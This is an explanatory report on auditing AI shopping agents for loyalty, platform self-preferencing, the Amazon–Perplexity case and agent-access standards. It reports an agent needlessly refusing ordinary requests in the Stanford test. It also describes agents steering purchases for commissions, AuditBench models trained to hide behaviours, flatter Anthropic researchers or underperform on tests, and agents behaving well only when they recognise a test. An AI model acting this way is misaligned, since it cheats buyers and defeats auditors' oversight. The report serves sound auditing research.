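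The same method could estimate, in dollars, how much a commission sways the agent. An auditor would raise the paying seller's price until the agent chose that seller only half the time. If this took a $9 increase, the commission would be worth $9 to the seller because it would offset a price $9 higher. Buecheler and colleagues used 1,152 trials to estimate the dollar value of each sentence they tested: six pairs of products, eight price levels and 24 repetitions. Running that many trials is practical for an auditor with automated access, but not for a shopper.

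The main difficulty is that outsiders cannot decide which sellers pay an agent's builder. A builder could let auditors change the commissions in a copy of its system. Without the builder's help, auditors could run two similar test shops and enrol one in the commission programme, or watch whether the agent's choices change when a real shop joins. Meta has not yet introduced its planned fee for Muse, so anyone who records Muse's choices now will have a baseline. Auditors would still have to separate the effect of payment from the effect of any benefits that come with it. For example, a shop that starts paying may also gain a faster checkout, which is a legitimate reason for an agent to prefer it.

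Mystery shoppers can test an agent as customers use it, much as the undercover clients in Boston tested financial advisers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini three times each. They asked each question on the public website and, a fraction of a second later, through the API, the connection that software developers use. On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12% of their source websites, and in 61% of comparisons they shared none. An audit through the API may therefore miss what consumers see. The researchers could not confirm that the website and API ran the same model, which is itself a problem for auditors.

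ChatGPT's answers also varied when it received the same question twice. Only about 18% of all the products named in the two answers appeared in both. If each answer named five products, the two would share about one and a half. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated different names for the same phone as different products.

Suppose an agent picks a certain shop 50% of the time when the shop pays nothing and 60% of the time when it pays. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 400 requests with payment and 400 without.

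### Keeping a record of rejected offers

A log could show the buyer what the approval screen leaves out. For each purchase, the agent would record the shops it searched, the offers it found, their prices and delivery terms, and why it rejected them. A buyer who saw the $200 coffee machine in the log could ask about it, and an auditor with thousands of logs could check whether the agent rejected cheap offers more often when the seller paid no commission.

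Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's API listed an average of 37 web pages from its searches, but the answer cited only about three. Gemini's API did not provide a comparable list of all its search results. Even a full list would not show which pages had influenced the recommendation.

A log also can't list offers from shops the agent never searched, so a builder could hide steering by having the agent skip shops that don't pay the builder. Auditors would have to search independently to find those offers. The builder could also edit the log later, unless the system signed and time-stamped each entry when the agent made its choice.

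The agent's stated reasons are the least reliable part of a log, but comparing many logs can reveal a false one. If an agent cites slow delivery to reject offers only when the seller pays no commission, delivery speed is probably not the real reason.

### Publishing instructions and commissions

A builder could publish the instructions it gives its agent and the commission it receives from each seller. Anyone reading the instructions in the flight-booking experiments, for example, would have found the sentence that favoured sponsors. Auditors could also use the list of commissions to decide which sellers to compare.

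Published instructions prove little if the builder runs a different version, or if it has trained a preference into the model itself.

Making commissions public may not help individual shoppers much either, since warnings and "Sponsored" labels had little effect on people's choices in the e-book experiment. But people who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. Salvi and colleagues found that about 80% of the books these people named were sponsored when the chatbot tried to persuade them openly, and 68% when it hid its intent.

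Complaints from the minority of users who notice persuasion could therefore help an auditor decide what to test. They would help much less if the agent only reordered its results. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, only 38% of the books that suspicious users named were sponsored.

### Asking a second agent

A buyer can ask another builder's agent to check a purchase before approving it. The second agent may well use different sources. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared an average of 5.4% of the source websites they displayed, and they shared none in 77% of comparisons.

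Disagreement between agents is weak evidence of disloyalty. ChatGPT's recommendations differed from those in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, about as much as they differed from its own earlier answers. Two agents may also agree because the same sellers pay both builders or because both agents favour the same well-known brands, so agreement doesn't prove loyalty.

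When a buyer uses a second agent to check the first, a narrow question works better than asking for another recommendation. If the first agent chose a $210 coffee machine, the buyer can ask the second to find the same model for less, with the same warranty and delivery. A cheaper offer is useful whatever the first agent's motives were. The check is less helpful if the first agent steered the buyer to the wrong product, because the second would only look for a better price on it.

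### What secure hardware can prove

Buyers cannot see whether a builder runs the software it has published, but attestation offers a way to check. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a secure area of a computer chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the program as it loads. After the program has run, the chip signs a document containing that fingerprint and a second one, of the question and answer. Anyone with the published program can calculate its fingerprint and see whether it matches the program fingerprint in the document, because changing even one line of the program would change the fingerprint.

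*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a published safety filter, without revealing the agent itself. The check caught all 210 attempts to alter the filter, the signed document or the answer. Responses and filtering took about a third longer than on an ordinary server, and the secure server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

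A shopping service could use the same approach to prove that a published program had removed all commission data before its agent ranked the offers. This would rule out one simple form of steering, but an agent trained to favour paying sellers might still recognise them by name. Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can similarly study a published safety filter and design an agent to get around it. They used an outside company's model, so their proof covered the filter and the request to that company but not how the model worked.

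Attestation can cover the model too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes which versions of the model, supporting software and system prompt it has approved, so that outsiders can verify them. A shopping agent's builder could use such a service to show that the published instructions were the ones in use.

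*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link a model to its test results. An auditor loads a confidential test into secure hardware, and a builder loads a confidential model. The hardware runs the test and publishes a signed score. When someone later uses the model, the hardware confirms that it is the one that was tested, so a builder could not pass a loyalty test with one model and then serve customers with another.

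That prototype ran a small open model on ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80, compared with 12 cents on a standard graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal price. *Attestable Audits* tested general knowledge, summaries and toxic language, but not shopping.

The hardware for this kind of proof exists, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the model APIs from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI offered it. The paper judged that the companies could comply if a regulator required it within two or three years. Even then, the proof would show only which software ran, so a model that favors sellers who pay would still produce a valid signature.

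### Searching a model for hidden objectives

Auditors can also examine the model itself for objectives that its builder has not disclosed. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams of investigators found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The experiment shows that such searches can work, but it involved only one model, and the investigators knew that something was hidden in it.

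*AuditBench* repeats the exercise with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours include subtle self-promotion and a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and had up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. That tool used another AI model to write many varied openings for the hidden-behaviour model to complete, and the completions revealed what the model had learned in training. Tools for examining the model's internals generally helped less. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across all the tools, it was 51% for the easiest group and 22% for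 the hardest, where no tool did much better than conversation alone.

These rates may understate what an auditor of shopping agents could achieve. The investigator used a small model, had limited time and had no specific behaviour to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often encountered relevant evidence without forming the right hypothesis. Someone checking an agent's loyalty can start with the hypothesis that it favours sellers who pay. Ordinary questioning also reliably exposed self-promotion, which is encouraging because an agent that promotes its builder's products would behave similarly.

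However, the researchers planted each behaviour deliberately, using narrow training. A preference that emerged gradually while a company trained its agent to earn more might leave fewer traces. Failing to find a hidden preference is therefore weak evidence that the agent is loyal, but finding one could explain why a paired test showed favouritism.

### What payment mandates and agent identity prove

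Payment companies are building systems to deal with fraud, stolen cards and disputes about what a buyer approved. People might mistake these systems for proof that an agent is on the buyer's side. AAIF, a foundation that works on open standards for AI agents, describes the main systems.

| System | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | Did the buyer authorise this purchase? |
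| Verifiable Intent (Mastercard and Google) | Can the shop and the card issuer check that approval for themselves? |
| Web Bot Auth (led by Cloudflare) | Which agent sent this request to the website? |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa and Cloudflare) | Is a verified agent browsing or trying to pay? |

Payments Dive describes two ways the Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates. If the buyer is present, their request creates an "intent mandate", and the agent then asks them to approve a "cart mandate" that fixes the items and price. If the buyer is absent, the intent mandate sets conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can create the cart mandate itself once an offer meets them.

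If a buyer signs an intent mandate for a particular coffee machine at up to $240, a purchase at $210 meets its terms whether the agent was loyal, careless or steering the purchase for someone else's benefit. The mandate proves that the buyer allowed the purchase, which could make it harder for the buyer to complain afterwards.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops tell a customer's agent from a malicious program. A signed request shows the shop which agent is visiting and whether it is there to browse or pay. According to Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, Visa also wants to check that the card belongs to the person who delegated the purchase, and to log the agent's actions to help settle disputes. But an agent can identify itself honestly to a shop even if it chose that shop for the commission.

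These systems could still help auditors. Mandates record requests and purchases in a standard form, so volunteers could share them easily. If builders added the rejected offers, auditors would have most of the data they need to look for steering. But the records would first have to be secure. AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 weaknesses in the protocols of three agent-shopping platforms.

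### How Consumer Reports and Stanford are trying to measure loyalty

At the same webinar, the legal technologist Dazza Greenwood said that companies can log identity and consent but have not yet formally defined or measured loyalty. Consumer Reports and Stanford University are working on defining and measuring it.

Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, an account of an April 2025 workshop at Stanford, gives the example of a man who asks an agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. Participants proposed independent audits and simulated markets to check whether such an agent puts the buyer's interests ahead of commissions and advertising.

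A trust label for shoppers would need a more exact definition of loyalty. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a meeting with the GliaNet Alliance, which promotes fiduciary duties for technology companies. Participants disagreed about whether a loyal agent should only avoid harming its user or also advance the user's interests. Some wanted three grades of loyalty, while others wanted a pass or fail. They also discussed whether Consumer Reports, a new professional association or some other body should award the label.

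The definition of loyalty affects what a tester would measure. If loyalty means only avoiding harm, an agent that buys a good coffee machine for $210 might pass even if there was a $200 offer. If loyalty means advancing the buyer's interests, the agent should have found the $200 offer or explained why it was worse.

Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* argues that loyalty depends on an agent's individual choices and also on how an organisation governs the agent, uses customers' data, controls the agent's instructions, handles communication with other agents, and manages identity and payments. A paired test may miss some failures in these areas. For example, an agent could choose every product fairly and still reveal the buyer's maximum price to a seller's agent.

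Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes plans for a neutral rating service that would test agents in simulated settings and use an AI model to judge their behaviour. Stanford commissioned an early version of such a test, which Greenwood (2026) presents in *Loyal Agent Evals*. The test breaks loyalty into specific promises, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and asking for confirmation before buying, and checks an agent's answers in 47 scenarios. In one, the agent must recommend a television under $800 while its builder earns a 3% commission on some sets.

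Greenwood ran the test on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with instructions that spelled out its duties to the user. The scoring program for conflicts of interest could assess three scenarios, and the model passed all of them. This is very little evidence, because a model that failed 63% of such scenarios would still pass three in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 passes in a row.

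A more fundamental problem is that the scoring uses a single answer to judge whether a commission influenced a recommendation, and one answer can't show what the agent would have recommended without the commission. One of the three passes went to a recommendation that never explicitly disclosed the affiliate relationships. Repeating each scenario with a different seller paying the commission would make the evaluation a paired test.

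An earlier run showed how a test can give false reassurance. The program recorded a pass because it found no mention of payment, even though the scenario gave it no way to check for a conflict. Greenwood then changed the program to mark such cases as not applicable, which it did for 44 of the 47 scenarios in the later run.

The test also showed a drawback of making an agent cautious. A second AI model judged that the agent had behaved as it should in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios. In the other seven, the agent had refused a request that it should have handled. For example, when asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that this was outside its authority. A loyalty rating should count needless refusals as failures, because an agent that refuses such requests is not much help, even if it never steers anyone.

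Greenwood calls the results a baseline for the method, not a certificate for any product. The sample was small, the agent was not one that consumers use, and an AI judge may share the weaknesses of the AI it is judging.

### Personalisation, updates and agents that recognise a test

Personalisation makes loyal and disloyal choices look alike. If one customer gets a $210 coffee machine and another gets a $150 one, the agent may be responding to their different preferences. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) shows how much the stated goal matters. When the models were asked to choose the best car for a particular user instead of the best car in general, GPT-5's agreement with the test's preferred answer rose from 5% to 59%, and Claude Opus's rose from 7% to 63%.

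A small difference in wording could therefore hide the effect of a commission. In a paired test, both requests need the same wording and the accounts need similar histories. An auditor also cannot treat every departure from the "right" answer as disloyalty, because GPT-5 missed the preferred car about four times in ten even with the better instruction. The preferred answers were also imperfect. Always choosing the least popular car would have matched them 86% of the time, more often than any of the models did.

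An auditor who tested only new accounts would miss steering that depends on who the customer is, such as the extra sponsored recommendations that wealthy-seeming customers received in the flight experiment. To detect it, the auditor would need accounts with different shopping histories and apparent incomes, or volunteers willing to share records of real purchases.

Updates can make a result out of date before it is published, and a company can change an agent's instructions or search tools without changing its model. Greenwood could not pin the Stanford test to an exact model version, and ChatGPT's public website did not show Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues which model had answered their questions. A rating would need to name the version tested and expire when the builder changed the agent. Auditors could then rerun an automated set of paired tests after each update, which costs far less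 than designing a new study.

An agent may also behave well only when it recognises a test. One hidden behaviour in *AuditBench* was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The AI investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some versions when it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. In another exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, investigators who could see only the models' inputs and outputs could not identify which models deliberately performed badly on tests.

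The builder could cause the same problem without training the model to recognise anything. It could give known auditors a neutral version of the agent, or remove commissions from the accounts they use. Attestation could show that auditors and customers had the same software, but not that they saw the same offers.

Auditors can make this kind of cheating harder by testing without notice, through ordinary customers' accounts and with real purchases. They can also compare the results with customers' logs. If an agent chose paying sellers in 40% of ordinary purchases but only 25% of closely matched tests, the auditors would have reason to suspect that it was treating the tests differently.

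## What happens when one company owns the agent and the shop?

A company that owns both a shopping agent and a shop can make buying cheaper and easier, but it usually earns more when the agent buys from its own shop. Bundling an agent with the same company's shop, phone, browser, payment service or advertising business can weaken the agent's loyalty to the buyer in three ways. The company can make its agent the default, so few people try another. The agent can favour the company's own products. And the company can keep other builders' agents out of its shop, so even a loyal agent cannot buy there when that shop has the best offer. Evidence from search engines and online marketplaces supports all three concerns, though it shows harm to rivals more clearly than harm to buyers.

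### Defaults and the agents people never try

The best evidence on defaults comes from web search. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple, Samsung and other companies to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers. Google spent $26.3 billion on these payments in 2021.

In a field experiment published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested why American desktop users stay with a default search engine. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so most had not stayed with Google to avoid the trouble of changing a setting. The researchers paid other users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33% of them then preferred to keep using it. When the researchers switched people's default from Google to Bing, many never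 switched back.

If people treat shopping agents the same way, a screen that asks them to pick one would change little, because they would pick the name they know. A free trial of a rival might do more. Once an agent has stored a household's sizes, tastes and card details, leaving it is also harder than leaving a search engine. But the market is young, and Muse and Instinct gained users quickly without being the default on any phone.

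Judge Mehta's September 2025 remedy covers AI assistants as well as search. It bars Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome or its AI assistant, Gemini. Google may still pay a phone maker to make Gemini the default if the phone maker can also offer rivals, and a later order limits such deals to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

The remedy binds only Google, so Meta can still put Muse inside WhatsApp, which already has an enormous audience. In October 2025, Meta also changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose AI assistants. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change that December.

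### When the company that ranks the offers also sells them

The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service, Google Shopping, in search results. Google showed its own service at or near the top of the page, while its algorithms demoted rival comparison sites. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four, and about 95% of clicks went to results on page one. The Commission found that visits to Google's service had grown 45-fold in Britain since the conduct began, and that visits to some rivals had suddenly fallen by as much as 85%. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024.

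The US Federal Trade Commission had investigated similar conduct and closed the case in January 2013, concluding that Google could plausibly defend its changes as improvements for users. The European case is strong evidence that position in search results moves traffic away from competitors, but much weaker evidence that shoppers paid more, which the European Commission did not need to measure.

Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay studied how Amazon ranks its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the search results they saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar observable features, an advantage 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products. Amazon might have had good reasons that the researchers could not see, such as fewer returns. In a later field experiment, the researchers hid Amazon's brands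 from some shoppers, who mostly chose comparable products instead. That suggests a shopper steered to an Amazon brand usually gets something close to what they would have bought otherwise.

These studies cover favouritism within one store, but a company that owns both the agent and the store has more to gain by keeping the buyer in its store. Suppose three shops sell equally good coffee machines, and the company earns the following amounts.

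| Offer | Price to the buyer | The company earns |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own brand | $205 | $40 |
| Independent seller in the company's store | $200 | $30 |
| Another shop | $190 | $0 |

If the agent chooses the company's own brand over the independent seller's machine, the company earns $10 more and the buyer loses $5. If it chooses that brand over the other shop's machine, the company earns $40 more and the buyer loses $15. An audit limited to products in the company's store would miss the buyer's $15 loss. Amazon offers some goods from other shops through Buy for Me, but it chooses when to show them.

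### What buyers gain from a single owner

An agent that belongs to the shop can read stock levels, prices and past orders directly. An outside agent often has to open pages, interpret them and click, which takes more computing power and goes wrong more often. The shop's agent also doesn't need the customer's password, since the customer has already signed in. If Alexa for Shopping orders the wrong size from Amazon, the customer has one company to complain to. If an outside agent makes the same mistake, its builder and the shop might blame each other.

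Single ownership can also lower prices, because two companies that each add a profit margin charge more than one company would. Suppose a shop pays $100 for each coffee machine and sells 200 − *p* of them a month at a price of *p* dollars. If a separate builder charges the shop a fee of *f* for each sale, the shop's most profitable price is

(200 + 100 + *f*) / 2 = 150 + *f*/2.

The shop then sells 50 − *f*/2 machines, so the builder earns *f* × (50 − *f*/2), which is highest when the fee is $50. At that fee, the shop charges $175 and sells 25 machines. A company that owned both the agent and the shop would charge $150, sell 50 machines and make a larger total profit. So a buyer could do better with an agent that searches only its owner's shop than with an independent one that charges a high commission.

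The example gives both companies a lot of freedom to set prices. If many shops sold the same machine, each could add only a little margin, and the buyer would lose more by not seeing their offers. The double margin also disappears if the buyer pays for the agent by subscription, as with Dots. The other benefits do not always require common ownership either. A shop can let an outside agent read its stock and sign in without a password, if both sides agree on how.

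### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has a strong financial reason to keep outside agents away. It earned $47 billion from advertising services in the first nine months of 2025, and an agent can go straight to an item and skip the sponsored listings around it (Practical Ecommerce, 2026).

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to add an identifying label to the Assistant's requests, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, Amazon compared agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which identify themselves and accept a business's decision on whether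 to deal with them, while Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permissions as its user.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, in federal court in San Francisco. The complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The complaint relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

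On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if Amazon's customers had. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes her reasoning and the appeals court's response.

Perplexity appealed, arguing that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals. Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), as did Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, in the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). At the hearing on June 11, one judge worried about unintended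 consequences of applying a decades-old fraud law to AI.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction. Its decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without permission, and the panel read "whoever" as a person or company. Because the Assistant is a tool, either its user or Perplexity must have accessed Amazon's computers.

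To decide who accessed Amazon, the panel traced how the data moves. Suppose a Comet user asks the Assistant to find a coffee machine on Amazon. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests the page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which analyse it and send back an instruction, such as where to click. The browser then clicks. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the brief from EFF, Mozilla and others gave the clearest account of this process, and that it matched how both parties described their systems. The panel concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

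Earlier cases did not settle the question. Facebook had won a case against Power Ventures, whose own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. Another court had refused to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that passively collected data already on users' computers. The Assistant does more than that extension, but Perplexity, like BrandTotal, did not communicate directly with the website's servers. The panel also applied the principle that courts should read unclear criminal laws narrowly. Under Amazon's interpretation, people could have committed a crime by using an AI browser in their own accounts.

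California's law defines access more broadly, but the panel held that it also applies to the person who gains or causes the access, so the state claim was likely to fail for the same reason.

Amazon had also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. The panel found the evidence of this harm weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns did not convince it either. The evidence of harm could hardly have been strong without a comparison of what the Assistant bought and what customers would have bought themselves. Amazon's argument about price and product choice also applies to its own agents.

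Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on September 10, and the case went back to the lower court.

### What Amazon can still do

The ruling did not require Amazon to give Comet access. The panel warned, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The decision concerned one temporary order, two anti-hacking laws and the evidence available at that stage. In a footnote, the panel added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

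Breaking those terms could support a claim for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray also mentions unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property, here a computer server). In an earlier case, the data company hiQ, which had copied public LinkedIn profiles, won an important anti-hacking ruling against LinkedIn in 2022. But the lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

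Amazon's customers have agreed to its terms too. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now pursue people who use agents, since the panel held that those people were accessing the site. Suing shoppers would be bad business, but Amazon could more easily close or suspend their accounts. Goldman sees no simple answer. If courts enforce every website's terms, people could break the law by visiting a site without checking what it allows, but ignoring those terms would give sites less protection against hostile programs.

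Amazon can also use technical blocks, such as detecting automated behaviour and limiting how quickly a visitor can load pages. A weaker tool is robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Amazon used it to tell several of OpenAI's programs to stay away, but the programs can legally ignore it, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes.

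The ruling may offer little protection to the agents that became popular that autumn. Because Muse runs in Meta's cloud, its requests to shops' websites come from Meta's computers, not the user's. Cooley warns that agents built this way face a greater legal risk, because the panel did not decide whether direct contact between servers would count as access by the company. The reasoning in Perplexity's case could therefore cover one builder but not another, even if a buyer gave both their agents the same order.

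### How Amazon and other retailers treat agents

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta's AI agent. Meta refused, and in September 2026 Amazon blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*; Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

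Some of the stated concerns are reasonable. *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the example of agents refreshing a page 500 times a minute to get a new product first, which could crash a site if thousands did it at once. But Amazon has been less protective of other retailers' sites. Gehan and McLaughlin reported for The Information that when Buy for Me began showing small shops' products in Amazon's search results, some owners complained that Amazon had never asked permission.

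Other retailers' policies vary, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes three. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the fashion brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout. Walmart sells through Google's Gemini, but when a shopper picks a Walmart product, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket and handles the rest of the purchase.

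Policies also change. When PPC Land covered Amazon's blocks in 2025, neither Walmart nor eBay had introduced similar ones, but eBay's terms have banned unauthorised "buy-for-me" agents since February 2026. The restaurant-booking service Resy has threatened to delete the accounts of people who use agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

Losing access to Amazon matters more to a buyer than losing access to most other shops. PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. That figure includes people who asked a chatbot for ideas and then bought the product themselves, which they can still do under a block on agents. But when a buyer delegates the whole purchase, the block will often rule out the shop they would otherwise have used.

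### Three standards for letting agents in

An agent builder that had to make a separate arrangement with every shop would probably work with only the largest ones. Open standards remove that need by giving agents and shops a common way to deal with each other. Three of them cover different parts of a purchase.

Google's Universal Commerce Protocol covers most of a shopping trip. An agent and a shop each publish a profile of what they can do, and they use the functions they share. Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP* lists the main steps: the agent searches a catalogue, fills a cart, creates a checkout, hands over to the buyer if necessary and tracks the order. During checkout, the agent can also enter a discount code or confirm that the buyer accepts a final sale. Handa (2026), in *Universal Commerce Protocol*, traces the protocol's growth from the January 2026 release, which covered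 checkout, payment and orders. Later releases added catalogues, carts and account linking, then reward schemes and local pickup or delivery, and the developers are extending it to restaurants and hotels.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe created for Instant Checkout in 2025, deals mainly with the last steps of a purchase. The agent sends the shop a basket, and the shop replies with the total and delivery options. After the buyer confirms, the agent passes on a payment token that works only for that purchase. The shop remains the seller and can reject the order.

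Sierra and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, which they call Poppy, on October 6, 2026. It is meant to let a customer limit what an agent may do in an existing account. Neither of the other standards was designed mainly for that. Sierra and Meta published a first draft on October 9 and version 1.0 in mid-November.

### One visit under the Personal Agent Protocol

Without such a standard, a shop either blocks the agent or lets it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer could. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes several levels of access between these two. For example, a hotel can let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the customer signs in, and require approval for a booking.

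Suppose someone asks an agent to exchange a jacket that isn't warm enough. The visit could go as follows.

1. The agent opens a file named poppy.json at a fixed address on the shop's website. The file names the company, lists the permissions an agent can request and explains how to reach the shop's data, web pages or own agent. The buyer's agent checks that the sign-in service really belongs to the shop.
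2. The agent starts a session without signing in. It can ask whether a warmer jacket is in stock and what the returns policy is, but it cannot see the customer's account.
3. To find the order, the agent requests access. The customer signs in on the shop's own page, so the agent never needs the password, and chooses what to allow. Version 1.0 has separate permissions for seeing orders and for changing them. Shops can also let an agent sign in with the customer's details.
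4. The agent looks up the order and arranges the exchange, either by exchanging data with the shop's systems, by using its website or by talking to its agent. In a conversation, each side must disclose whether a person or an AI is speaking.
5. If the shop supports it, it sends back the exact exchange it proposes. The customer approves that version, and the agent confirms it. If the shop changed the terms, the customer would have to approve them again.
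6. The agent keeps the access it received until the customer or the shop withdraws it.

Charles (2026), who wrote software for the first draft, describes another protection in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*. The agent gives each company a different identifier for the same customer, so two shops cannot use these identifiers to match their records.

If the warmer jacket costs $20 more, the customer has to pay another way, because the protocol does not yet cover payments linked to an approval. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean review of the new version, also found that adoption was less complete than the announcement suggested. Sierra announced that every Shopify store would publish a Poppy file automatically, and that Muse now looks for one on every site it visits. But on November 17 the three Shopify stores the reviewer checked still had files for version 0.4, which an agent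 built only for 1.0 cannot use. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings, while the lender Synchrony is still exploring what to offer.

### Who sets the rules of entry

All three standards are open for others to use, but a few companies decide how they develop.

| Standard | Who leads it | Who sets the terms of a visit | Rules on the agent's loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Commerce Protocol | A technical council of ten companies, including Google, Shopify, Amazon and Meta | The shop decides which functions to offer; the agent's builder decides which to use | None on choosing the best offer; "loyalty" refers to shops' reward schemes |
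| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | The shop sets prices and accepts orders; the builder decides how to present them | None on choosing the best offer |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Sierra and Meta, with more than 100 design partners | The shop decides which permissions exist; the customer chooses among them | None on choosing the best offer, but customers can limit what an agent sees and changes |

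Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the Universal Commerce Protocol's council in April 2026 (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026). According to PPC Land (2026), the new members had taken conflicting positions on how open shopping by AI agents should be. Amazon can help write the standard and still refuse to let other companies' agents buy from its store, because a shop that uses the standard doesn't have to accept every agent.

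The Personal Agent Protocol, founded by Sierra and Meta, has support from at least one of Meta's rivals. OpenAI joined as a design partner within days, but Amazon, Google and Anthropic were not among the partners named in October, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md. Both founders have interests of their own, since Sierra works for sellers and Meta plans to charge sellers for sales through Muse.

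In the opinion piece *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026), a commercial adviser, argues that companies can profit from a free standard by controlling what surrounds it: how agents discover shops, which permissions customers see first, and who can observe the sessions. Most customers will accept the recommended permissions, so whoever recommends them largely decides what agents can do. A company that sees sessions at many shops could also learn what people want and how much they will pay. Neely adds that the protocol's announcement had much more on companies' access and control than on what happens when an agent's interests conflict with its customer's.

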